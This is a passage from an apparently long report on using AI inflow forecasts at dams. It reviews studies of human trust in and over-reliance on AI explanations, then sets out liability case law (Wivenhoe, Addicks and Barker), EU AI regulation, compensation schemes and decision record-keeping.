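Players finished the second game with 3,000 fewer tokens on average than in the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. The order of the games may explain part of this, because everyone received the fuller forecasts first and the second game began with a flood in which most players lost 7,000 tokens. Of the 86 who had kept the gate closed, 72 opened it in the next round. The forecast for that round was also higher, so it is unclear how many were reacting to the loss.

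Reservoir releases are harder to decide than they would be if each decision were separate, because releasing too much this month leaves less water for the next. Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with a role-playing game in *An Experiment on Risk-Based Decision-Making in Water Management Using Monthly Probabilistic Forecasts*. An earlier account of the game, *Risk-based decision making in water management using probabilistic forecasts*, describes how players chose each month's release using a probabilistic inflow forecast, then saw the actual inflow and discussed the consequences.

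People may also use only part of a probabilistic forecast. *River Forecast Application for Water Management* describes a workshop where participants made reservoir decisions in several scenarios. They used the forecasts, but generally didn't use the probabilities to limit the risk from unlikely extremes. That would be a serious weakness in forecast-informed operations, where the release can depend on the wettest few forecasts in the ensemble.

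### Weather forecasters and AI guidance

Weather forecasters, like dam operators, have to decide under time pressure which of many forecasts to believe. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service for about 90 minutes each. They showed each forecaster one of two experimental AI products, which predicted either severe hail or storm type, and asked the forecaster to rate its trustworthiness from 0 to 10 before and after learning more about it.

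The forecasters' first trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven who saw the hail product declined to give a rating because they knew too little about it. Seeing the product's test results then raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, and information about the AI technique raised it for 13. Learning who had developed the product raised trust for 11 and made no difference to the other five. Whether the researchers described the product as AI or only as "new guidance" made no meaningful difference to these findings.

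Several forecasters trusted a product more because its output matched their own understanding of how storms develop. This check is reasonable, since a forecast that contradicts basic meteorology is probably wrong. But a forecast helps an operator most when it correctly predicts something unexpected, and this check would lower trust in such a forecast.

The forecasters said they come to trust a tool by using it repeatedly and learning where it fails. One said that a model's success elsewhere wouldn't convince them until they had tried it a few times themselves. In training before the storm season, they wanted to know how a model had been built, but during an event they mainly wanted to compare its forecast with observations and similar forecasts. Cains and colleagues measured only trust, so the study can't show whether the forecasters would have followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

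In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a display more like the ones dam operators might receive. They built it for an AI model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. The display had three kinds of explanation: the model's past accuracy in similar types of rain, a heatmap showing which parts of the radar image had influenced the forecast, and the model's confidence at each location. Four forecasters from South Korea's national weather agency used five-point scales to rate one version without explanations and two with them.

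The participants trusted the versions with explanations more, but found the heatmap hard to understand. They thought they were unlikely to use either the heatmap or the confidence display at work, because both took effort to read and forecasters often have to decide quickly. The paper's abstract claims that explanations increase "decision utility", but this claim rests on the opinions of four people, and the researchers didn't record any forecasting decisions.

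The confidence display also shows how operators could trust an explanation more than they should. Before the researchers corrected the display, the model's stated confidence in its six-hour-ahead forecasts differed from its real accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points, and forecasters could not have seen this by looking at the display. The correction reduced the gap to less than one point.

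Kim and colleagues found that the model forecasts rain at a given place mainly from radar data within about 150 kilometres of it. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that forecasts for three or more hours ahead are partly guesswork. A forecaster could learn this once, in training, and apply it to every forecast, which may make it more useful on shift than any heatmap.

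### Factory operators and software users

Factory operators do similar work, but the evidence from factories is fairly weak. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested two warning displays with three experienced operators of an industrial press. One display gave only a warning and an error code, and the other added the cause, the AI's confidence and a recommended action. With the fuller display, the operators' trust was steadier and they were more aware of what the machine was doing.

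Apak measured response time, accuracy, trust and workload, but the paper describes only general patterns and doesn't give the scores. The operators worked through the same four faults with both displays, so they may have done better with the second display because they remembered the faults. The study had only three participants, so it is best treated as a source of ideas. One is that operators may distrust even a correct warning if it interrupts their routine or they can't see how to respond to it.

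Operators' ratings of explanations may be misleading. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, a European research project on heavy industry, reports that operators often don't distinguish between an AI model and the explanation of its output, so an operator who says "I trust it" may mean either one. The project also found that trust depends on whether workers can control the AI and whether it remains useful in their daily tasks, which a short test can't measure.

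In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten machine learning experts and ten novices to try software that offered SHAP and two other kinds of explanation. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than the experts, who wanted more detail, but the difference in ratings could be due to chance. One participant in five failed the task of producing and interpreting a SHAP explanation. The researchers conclude that explanations increased confidence in the software, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. It is also unclear which group dam operators would resemble, since many know their river extremely well but have never trained a model.

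### Explanations in a chat and on a dashboard

The best measurements of reliance come from drone security, the field furthest from dams. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to judge whether an AI system had correctly identified cyberattacks on drones. All of them had some experience with AI, but they weren't necessarily drone operators. Each person reviewed 20 alerts. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about six, and the researchers made sure that its stated confidence didn't indicate when it was right.

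A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with SHAP charts, what-if tests and other explanations, and the rest could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice after first being wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
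| Held firm against bad advice after first being right | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Agreed with the AI in the end | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The pattern is similar to the worked example above, but stronger. People without explanations relied too little on the AI, rejecting about two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Explanations made them accept more of it and raised their overall accuracy. But people with explanations also gave up far more of their own correct judgements, and those who used the chatbot kept theirs in only about one case in nine.

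Anyone who accepted all of the AI's verdicts would have been right 70% of the time. Chatbot users were right almost exactly that often, and dashboard users did a little better. So in this experiment, explanations mostly stopped people from wrongly overruling the AI and did little to help them recognise its errors.

The chatbot's users were the least likely to resist a wrong verdict, but the ratings did not show this. Average trust was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, and participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher overall. A supplier who surveyed these users would probably have chosen the chatbot.

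Some of the differences the paper reports are less certain than they appear. Its statistical tests compare all three groups at once, and the results look too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so widely. A rough recalculation from the published averages and spreads still supports the fall in self-reliance between the verdict-only group and the chatbot group. The difference between the dashboard and the chatbot and the increase in accepting good advice could both be due to chance. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, and a newer model might explain the evidence differently.

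The participants were reviewing past incidents, so they had no rising river or deadline to deal with. They also hadn't used the system for long, whereas a dam operator may have used the same forecasts for several years. The experiment is a reason to test for over-reliance at dams, but its percentages probably don't apply there.

### Why explanations change what people do

One likely reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, so a clear account of the causes may make even a bad forecast seem well founded. This is consistent with the ratings from the Korean forecasters, who trusted the explained versions more even though they found the heatmap hard to understand. A confusing chart may also make operators distrust a good forecast if they don't separate the model from its explanation.

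Explanations can also make a forecast easier or harder to check. If a display attributes a rise in inflow to heavy rain in one valley, an operator can look at the radar to see whether it is raining there. A summary such as "heavy rain on saturated ground" gives them less to check. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's smooth answers may have discouraged people from looking at the underlying measurements, while the dashboard kept the raw data in view, but they didn't test this directly.

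Explanations help only if operators have time to read them. The South Korean flood system described earlier was planned to check 223 sites every ten minutes. If 5% of the sites raised an alert, staff would have about 11 explanations to read. At one minute each, they would not finish before the next set arrived. They would have to accept or ignore most alerts without checking, however good the explanations were. The American forecasters said that they already have more information than they can use, so they have to choose what to look at.

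A visible error can reduce trust for a long time, as it seems to have done in Colorado. How much it should reduce trust can be partly calculated. Suppose a supervisor is 90% sure that a model misses one flood in ten, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it misses three in ten. After one missed flood, the supervisor should be 75% sure that the model has the lower miss rate, and after two in a row, 50%. One miss is therefore a reason for more caution, but weak evidence that the model is bad. Whether 75% is enough to keep relying on the model depends on what the forecast controls.

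An explanation might help people react sensibly to a forecast error. If the rain forecast was wrong, the river model may have worked correctly, and the operator should look for a better source of rain forecasts. Otherwise, the river model is suspect. None of these studies tested whether explaining an error after the event restores the right amount of trust.

### Designing a display for the people on shift

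The most common advice is to ask operators for their own estimate before showing them the AI's. This is worth doing for important releases, if only because nobody can measure reliance without it. A rough inflow range and a provisional release would be enough and take less than a minute. But an initial estimate doesn't prevent over-reliance by itself. The drone experiment also recorded people's own decisions first, and many people still abandoned correct decisions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding steps that make people stop and check the evidence, but they didn't test any.

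At a dam, such a step would make sense where a mistake would do the most harm. If an operator planned to release water ahead of a storm but decides against it after seeing the AI forecast, the display could require them to enter which measurement changed their mind, or to get a second person's agreement. A switch towards more caution could skip the step, unless the release itself would endanger people downstream or waste water that the region can't spare. This proposal follows from the costs in the worked example, but someone would still have to test whether it works.

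There is better evidence for showing probabilities. Players in the flood game made much more sensible decisions when they knew the chance of flooding, although the order of the games makes the size of the benefit uncertain. A display could show the probability next to the threshold for action in the operating rules, so staff don't have to judge the danger from how close a single predicted level is to the flood mark. It should also state the chance of extreme outcomes in words or numbers, since the workshop participants tended to overlook those outcomes.

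Both groups of weather forecasters valued information about the model's past performance, so the display should include it, showing failures as well as average performance. Its purpose is to make trust match the model's record, so it should lower trust in a poor model. A supplier who reports only that users' trust went up hasn't shown that the display works.

Staff should learn how the model works mostly in training before the flood season, when they have time to study it and practise on past floods, including some that the model got wrong. During a shift, the first screen can show only the forecast, its uncertainty, the latest measurements and any missing inputs, with attribution charts available to those who want them. If the software also explains the forecast in words, the measurements it mentions should appear beside the text. What-if runs suit the way reservoir managers already work,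 but they take time, so staff will probably use them more when planning than during a flash flood.

A dam operator can start collecting better evidence during parallel running. Staff would record their own decision, then look at the AI forecast and record whether they would change it. On randomly chosen days, they would also see the explanation. Real floods are too rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulated floods in which the AI sometimes forecasts too little water, puts the peak a day late or misses an upstream release. The operator should score the resulting releases and water levels, and count how often staff abandon a correct decision.

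Such a trial would take a lot of operators' time. A season in the Denver game took 15 to 30 minutes, so 700 cases where the operator was right and the AI was wrong would take at least 175 to 350 hours, plus the time for cases where they agreed or the AI was right. Shorter simulations would reduce this time, and several dam owners could share the same set of floods. Each operator would need to play many floods, because the Denver results suggest that differences between people can easily hide the effect of a better forecast.

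## Who is liable when a forecast-based decision causes damage

There is little or no case law on damage caused by AI flood forecasts, but courts have ruled on whether dam operators should have acted on ordinary rainfall forecasts. The fullest rulings followed the 2011 flood in Brisbane, Australia. A trial judge found the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam negligent, largely because they hadn't used the forecasts to decide how much water to release. An appeal court then cleared the dam's owner, mainly because it applied a more lenient legal standard.

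### The flood and the manual

Wivenhoe Dam, owned by the public authority Seqwater, stores drinking water for south-east Queensland and protects Brisbane and Ipswich from floods. It holds about 1,165 million cubic metres at its full supply level of 67 metres and has about as much flood space above that, according to Ford and Gardner (2021) in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*. Only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies upstream of the dam. Two large tributaries without flood-control dams join the river further down, so the engineers had to leave room in the channel for their water.

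The dam's operating manual ranked the engineers' objectives. Keeping the dam safe came first, then protecting urban areas, then avoiding disruption to rural life, mostly by keeping low bridges open. Ending the flood with a full water supply came fourth. The engineers had to choose among four strategies.

| Strategy | When it applied | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Lake predicted to exceed 67.25 m | Keep rural bridges open |
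| W2 | Lake predicted to exceed 68.5 m, river below damaging levels | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city |
| W3 | Lake predicted to exceed 68.5 m, river above damaging levels | Keep the flow at Moggill, on the edge of Brisbane, below 4,000 cubic metres per second |
| W4 | Lake predicted to exceed 74 m | Protect the dam |

The strategy depended on the lake's predicted level, which the manual required engineers to base on the "best forecast rainfall". An earlier version had relied on the observed level.

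On 2 January 2011, the engineers closed the gates and declared the flood event over, having lowered the lake to 67.1 metres after a wet December. The forecast was for no more than 10 millimetres of rain in four days. Closing the gates also let volunteers rescue lungfish from the pool below the spillway. A day later, the forecast was for up to 150 millimetres in three days.

The engineers declared a new flood event on 6 January and began releasing water on the afternoon of the 7th. For the next two days they kept releases low enough to leave the remaining bridges open, although the lake passed 68.5 metres on the morning of the 8th. Very heavy rain began on the 9th. That evening, a model run that included forecast rain predicted a lake level of 75.11 metres, well above the dam-safety threshold. Early the next day, a Brisbane City Council manager warned that damage would start at 3,500 cubic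 metres per second, not 4,000, and the engineers stopped opening the gates for about five hours.

On 11 January, inflow exceeded 11,000 cubic metres per second. The engineers raised the release to 7,464 that evening to protect the dam. The flow at Moggill peaked the next day at up to 10,700, of which the dam contributed between 4,200 and 5,300.

### The 2019 finding of negligence

A family company whose sports shop had flooded sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The defendants were Seqwater, the State of Queensland and SunWater, a state-owned company that Seqwater had hired to manage floods. Each defendant employed at least one of the four engineers. The case went to court in New South Wales, apparently because Queensland had no class-action law at the time.

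In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the defendants argued in the NSW Supreme Court that rainfall forecasts were too uncertain to determine releases. The engineers had instead calculated inflow from rain already on the ground, using forecasts for "situational awareness" and to reduce releases when rain was expected downstream. Justice Beech-Jones rejected this defence because the manual, which the engineers had helped to write, acknowledged that forecasts could be wrong but still required engineers to use them. A competent engineer had to follow the manual even if they disagreed with it.

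He also found that they used forecasts inconsistently. They planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead and assumed that no more rain would fall above the dam, but they allowed for rain below it during those hours, which was a reason to release less. They then assumed that the downstream rain would stop, leaving plenty of time to release water later. These assumptions all favoured holding water back.

The judge's choice among the available forecasts is the part of his reasoning most relevant to AI. The one-day forecast was the most accurate but too short for planning releases from such a large catchment. A competent engineer could reject the eight-day forecast as unreliable. The judge held that engineers had to use the four-day forecast and allow for its uncertainty, even though it was less accurate than the one-day forecast.

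He required more certainty from a forecast to justify releasing the city's drinking water than to justify emptying flood space. In his view, the engineers should have been willing to lower the lake below its full supply level, but by no more than the inflow expected from the one-day forecast.

The judge was wary of hindsight. More rain fell from 9 to 11 January than forecasters had generally predicted, but he found that about that much rain had always been a reasonable possibility. To decide who had suffered from the engineers' mistakes, he compared the actual flood with a simulation by the plaintiff's expert, whom the defendants cross-examined for 22 days. In the simulation, operators used one-day forecasts and continued flood operations from 2 January.

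A later judgment assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. SunWater and the State agreed in 2021 to pay A$440 million, according to the legal news site Lawyerly. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the lawsuit, confirms in *Current Stage of Case* that this settled their half of the liability. Seqwater appealed.

### Why the appeal court cleared Seqwater

In September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal ruled that Seqwater wasn't liable. The two courts differed on several points.

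| Question | Trial judge | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| What standard applied to Seqwater? | That of a reasonably competent flood engineer | Whether the conduct was so unreasonable that no public authority could properly consider it reasonable |
| Should releases have continued after 2 January? | Yes, because the ground was soaked and more rain was likely that season | Stopping was reasonable, given the dry forecast and a lake only 10 cm above full |
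| How should engineers predict the lake's level? | Assume no further releases | Include the releases already under way |
| Did the forecasts of 7 January require a switch to protecting the city? | Yes | They supported a switch, but a competent engineer could have decided otherwise |
| Was the five-hour pause on 10 January acceptable? | No | Yes, since the council had warned of damage at a lower flow |

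The more lenient standard comes from section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which protects public authorities when they carry out their functions. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), a law firm's note on the appeal, explains that the trial judge hadn't applied it because he didn't think flood control was one of Seqwater's legal functions. He also reasoned that the claim concerned mistakes by engineers, who aren't public authorities themselves. The appeal judges disagreed on both points. They thought it would be surprising if the law held staff to a different standard from the authority, since an authority like Seqwater can operate a dam only through trained staff.

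Section 36 allows for a range of reasonable opinions. The appeal judges noted that the engineers, all well trained and experienced, had agreed throughout the flood on what to do. The judges took this as evidence that the decisions weren't wildly unreasonable.

The disagreement about predicted levels was more technical, but it could change the strategy. Suppose a lake can take another 500 million cubic metres before it reaches its dam-safety level, and the four-day forecast implies an inflow of 700 million. If engineers assume no releases, the predicted inflow exceeds the available room by 200 million cubic metres, and they have to switch to protecting the dam. If they are already releasing 1,400 cubic metres per second and include four more days of this in the prediction, about 484 million cubic metres will leave, and the predicted level stays well below the threshold.

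The Court of Appeal's method gives a better estimate of the level the lake will reach. But it can underestimate that level if heavy rain downstream forces the engineers to cut the release, which was one of the trial judge's concerns. An operator can calculate both levels. A large gap between them means the plan depends on being able to keep the gates open.

The appeal judges expected engineers to keep reviewing their decisions as the forecast changed, but thought more than one release could be acceptable when the forecast was uncertain. They also considered when each forecast arrived. The trial judge had relied on forecasts for 7 January that weren't issued until 6 p.m. At 6 a.m., the engineers had seen a forecast of about 100 millimetres over four days, with the heaviest rain probably near the coast.

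Even if Seqwater had lost, many flooded residents might have received nothing from it. Ford and Gardner report that the best operation the experts proposed would still have produced a peak of about 8,300 cubic metres per second at Moggill. Only owners whose properties flooded because the river exceeded that flow could have recovered their losses. Even without any water from the dam, the tributaries would have produced about 5,800 cubic metres per second, enough to flood parts of the city.

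In April 2022 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal (The New Daily, *Queensland flood victims lose High Court fight*, 2022). This left the Court of Appeal's ruling in place, but the High Court did not endorse its reasoning. The A$440 million settlement also stood, so the two defendants that settled paid for half of the liability, even though the courts eventually decided that Seqwater was not liable.

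### What this means for an AI forecast

If an operator ignores an AI forecast and a flood follows, a court using the Australian reasoning would probably start with the operating manual. If the manual requires the official forecast, an operator who used that forecast would have a strong defence. If it requires the "best" forecast, liability would depend on how the forecasts had performed in local tests. If the operator's own hindcasts showed that the AI was clearly better three days ahead, the operator would need a good reason for leaving it out of a three-day decision.

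An operator who follows an AI forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily negligent. The operator's defense would be strongest if the dam's operating manual allowed the forecast and staff had tested it at that dam and compared it with current measurements. It would be much weaker if the manual specified another forecast, as Lake Mendocino's does. Queensland law protects a dam owner from civil liability only if staff follow the manual's procedures honestly and without negligence.

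Industry practice may not be much of a defence for dam operators. The Wivenhoe defendants cited a rule that protects professionals who follow a widely accepted practice, and argued that engineers elsewhere relied on rain already on the ground. The trial judge found no such general practice in Australia, and found that the use of forecasts usually depends on each dam's manual. An operator probably couldn't defend using AI just by showing that most other dams used it, or defend not using it just by showing that few did.

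Agreement among staff would also be less convincing if they had all looked at the same AI forecast, because they might all have relied on it too heavily. Four engineers who reach the same conclusion from different evidence provide much more reassurance, even though the agreement looks the same in the minutes of a meeting.

The lenient standard for public authorities may not protect a private hydropower company or a software supplier. For them, the trial judge's ordinary standard of reasonable care is probably the safer guide. It is also the better guide to good practice at a public dam, because section 36 only determines when an authority is liable and doesn't tell engineers how to run a dam.

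### US immunity and claims for taken property

In the United States, people flooded by a federal dam usually can't sue the government for negligence. The Flood Control Act of 1928 protects it from liability for flood damage, and another law protects many discretionary decisions by officials. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. LSU Law's *Hurricane Harvey Takings Cases* explains that flooded owners use this route by arguing that the government has taken a flowage easement, the right to send water across their land. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

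The Supreme Court strengthened these claims in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012). The Army Corps of Engineers had repeatedly departed from a dam's manual to help farmers downstream, and the resulting floods killed trees in a state wildlife area. The court ruled that even temporary flooding can be a taking. Judges have to consider how long and severe the flooding was, whether the government intended or could have foreseen it, what kind of land was affected, and what the owner could reasonably expect.

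The largest recent cases concern Addicks and Barker, two dams the Corps built in the 1940s to protect central Houston. The Corps bought only part of the land the reservoirs could cover, reasoning that the interest saved would exceed the probable damage. In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey dropped about 31 inches (79 centimetres) of rain upstream of the dams in four days, and the reservoirs flooded private land.

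In *Ablan v. US* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that the government had taken property upstream of the dams. The court treated the taking as permanent, although the case arose from one storm, because the dams' design made it foreseeable that such flooding would recur. It rejected the government's argument that it had acted out of necessity, because this wasn't an unforeseeable emergency and the government had protected people downstream by flooding property upstream.

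The trial court had awarded the owners of six test properties $454,535 in total, plus interest. The appeal judges allowed compensation for the easements and for destroyed belongings, but not for lost rent or temporary housing, so the trial court has to recalculate some of the awards.

The downstream owners' case involves forecasts more directly. The US Court of Federal Claims' *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (2026) describes how the Corps's outlook changed during the storm. On 25 August, its forecasting system predicted 23 inches of rain and that both reservoirs would spread beyond government land by the 28th. The next day the system predicted 30 inches, but the Corps didn't yet expect to have to release water. By the 27th, it expected mandatory releases from Addicks that night.

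The Corps opened the gates around midnight. The combined release eventually reached 13,800 cubic feet per second (391 cubic metres per second), almost seven times the normal limit. The manual required these releases once the reservoirs reached a certain level and kept rising, and both sides agreed that the Corps had followed it. The Corps estimated that a dam failure would have put 600,000 lives at risk.

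The court still ruled for the property owners in April 2026. It found both a temporary and a permanent taking, and more flooding than if the Corps had kept the gates closed, according to the legal publisher ELR's *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs* (2026). The owners had argued that the dams weren't in danger of "imminent failure", according to E&E News' *Army Corps made Texas flooding damage worse, federal judge says*. Following the manual helps protect a dam owner in Queensland, but it didn't prevent liability here because the claim didn't depend on fault.

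The outcomes of these cases could still change. The Federal Circuit declined to rehear the upstream case in April 2026. In July the government had not decided whether to seek Supreme Court review and asked to extend the deadline to 4 September, according to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026). The Chief Justice granted the extension. The downstream ruling comes from a trial court, so a higher court could overturn it.

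A better forecast might reduce the damage without removing the government's duty to pay. Suppose the Corps used an accurate AI forecast to release water early, deliberately flooding ten farms to save a town. This could be a taking even if the decision was sensible. If a new operating rule would flood the same farms about once every 20 years and cause $1 million of damage each time, planners should count an average cost of $50,000 a year. They could also buy flowage easements before adopting the rule.

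An accurate forecast could also be evidence that the flooding was foreseeable, but that isn't a good reason to avoid forecasts. The Federal Circuit judges found the upstream flooding foreseeable mainly because of the dams' design and the area's history of storms, which the Corps had known about for decades.

### The EU's rules for AI and software

Two EU laws could apply to AI forecasts at dams. The AI Act regulates AI systems before and during use, and the Product Liability Directive determines when people can claim compensation for damage caused by a defective product.

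Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and test it, make it log events automatically, and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system must keep these logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so the date that applies depends on the current text of the Act.

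It is unclear whether a forecast that only advises counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover an inflow forecast used for flood releases. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as water-pressure monitoring. A forecast may not fit that description, because it protects people only if someone acts on it.

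The Act also exempts some AI that performs a preparatory task or doesn't materially influence a decision. A supplier would struggle to claim that exemption for a forecast that normally determines how far staff open the gates, even if a person approves each release. How staff use the forecast should matter more than whether the supplier calls it advisory.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. A family could claim for a flooded home, but the company that led the Brisbane case couldn't have claimed for its shop.

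The directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice wasn't a defective product. A supplier might argue that a river forecast is information too. But the directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A forecast feed that controls an automatic gate is much closer to that example than a forecast emailed to a duty engineer.

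| Use of the forecast | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by the Product Liability Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens gates automatically at a hydropower or water-supply dam | Probably | Probably |
| Advises staff on flood releases at such a dam | Unclear | The software probably; the forecast itself may count as information |
| Schedules generation for profit | Probably not, unless it also affects safety | The software probably, but individuals would seldom suffer damage |
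| Warns the public of river flooding | Probably not as part of water supply | Unclear |

A forecast can be wrong without being defective, since even a calibrated model will sometimes give a low chance of flooding before a flood. A fault that removes the latest rainfall data while the display shows the forecast as normal would be a much stronger example of a defect. An operator's mistake wouldn't automatically excuse the supplier, because under the directive a manufacturer remains liable when someone else's actions also contributed to the damage.

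### Paying for a release that proved unnecessary

When an operator releases water for a storm that never comes, the cost and the benefit often fall on different people. Suppose a power company releases 10 million cubic metres over the spillway of a dam with a 100-metre drop. That water could have generated about 2,400 megawatt-hours, worth $120,000 at $50 each. If the release would prevent $5 million of flood damage in a town downstream, it is worthwhile if the chance of the flood exceeds 2.4%. But the company bears the whole cost and gains nothing from preventing the flood unless it would be liable for the damage.

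After Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, Japan's government made agreements with the owners of hydropower and water-supply dams to lower their reservoirs before major storms. Dam users usually lose little if the storm refills the reservoir. If it doesn't and they suffer a loss, guidelines from 2020 allow the government to compensate users on major rivers. The payment can cover the extra cost of generating power elsewhere or supplying water by other means.

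Compensation gives owners less reason to wait for a near-certain forecast before releasing water, but it could also make them too willing to release it, since somebody else pays. The agreement should therefore specify which forecast triggers a release and how much water to let out. If an AI forecast later replaces the one in the agreement, the parties need to recalculate how often the trigger will lead to an unnecessary release. A model whose forecasts are wetter or more variable could trigger more releases and raise the cost of the scheme even if the threshold stays the same.

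Without such an agreement, water users will often bear the loss themselves. Courts may consider that loss when they judge a decision to wait. The Wivenhoe appeal judges accepted that the engineers could reasonably avoid releasing more of Brisbane's drinking water while the forecast was dry.

### Contracts with forecast suppliers

A dam owner that loses a lawsuit may be barred by contract from recovering part of the cost from its forecast supplier. Seqwater tried to recover its liability and legal costs from SunWater, which it had hired to manage floods. Their contract excluded "indirect and consequential loss", and the trial judge in the NSW Supreme Court ruled that this exclusion covered the whole claim.

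Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability, for example to a year's fees. If a dam owner pays $50,000 a year for forecasts and has to pay $20 million after a flood, it could recover at most 0.25% of the loss under that limit. The owner should assume it will bear nearly all the cost, and check that its insurance covers decisions based on AI forecasts.

A limit on liability in the contract doesn't necessarily protect the supplier from claims by residents, who never agreed to it. The trial judge found that SunWater owed people downstream a duty of care for its flood management services. A company that supplies only a forecast has less control over the gates than SunWater did, so a court might not find that it owes the same duty. Under the EU directive, suppliers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to people injured by a defective product.

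Few suppliers would agree to pay whenever the weather differs from the forecast, but they are more likely to make commitments about things they control. The contract could require notice of model changes, an alarm when inputs are missing and a guaranteed delivery time. It should also let the dam owner keep every forecast and require the supplier to preserve the model version and its logs after a serious flood.

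### Records of the decision

The trial judge heard evidence in 2018, seven years after the Brisbane flood. One engineer accepted that he couldn't remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. The judge believed two others on disputed points only where independent evidence supported them. The appeal court later cleared their conduct, but a company held to the ordinary standard of care might be found liable.

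The records need to show what staff knew when they made the decision.

| Record | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|
| Forecast values, issue time, arrival time and model version | What did the model predict, and when could staff have used it? |
| A copy of the screen, including warnings and missing inputs | Did staff see the full range or only the median? |
| Other forecasts, river readings and reservoir levels | Was there evidence against the AI forecast? |
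| The manual rule that staff applied | Did the rule allow or require them to use this forecast? |
| The decision, the reason for it, and who made and approved it | Why did staff follow the forecast or override it? |
| Calls and messages from outside | Did new information change the plan, as the council's warning did in Brisbane? |

Software can save most of this automatically, but staff have to write the reason themselves, and "Used professional judgement" would be almost useless years later. A useful entry might read: "18:10. AI forecast 400 cubic metres per second, official forecast 600. Radar shows more rain than either forecast used. Using 600. Review at 21:00." This takes less than a minute to write and shows that the operator considered the AI forecast and had a reason to reject it.

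Staff should also record why they followed a forecast. If they write a reason only when they override the AI, accepting its forecast becomes the easier choice, and no one can tell from the log whether they checked the forecast first. On a quiet day, a standard entry would be enough. A fuller explanation makes sense when a release could endanger people, when forecasts disagree, or when the AI forecast changes the planned release.

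The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for a serious flood. The Brisbane lawsuit ran from 2014 to 2022, and people can generally bring claims under the EU directive for ten years after a product goes on sale. An operator should therefore keep the full record of any damaging flood for at least ten years, and longer if a lawsuit is under way. It should store its own copies of the forecasts, because the supplier may later replace the model and be unable to reproduce them.
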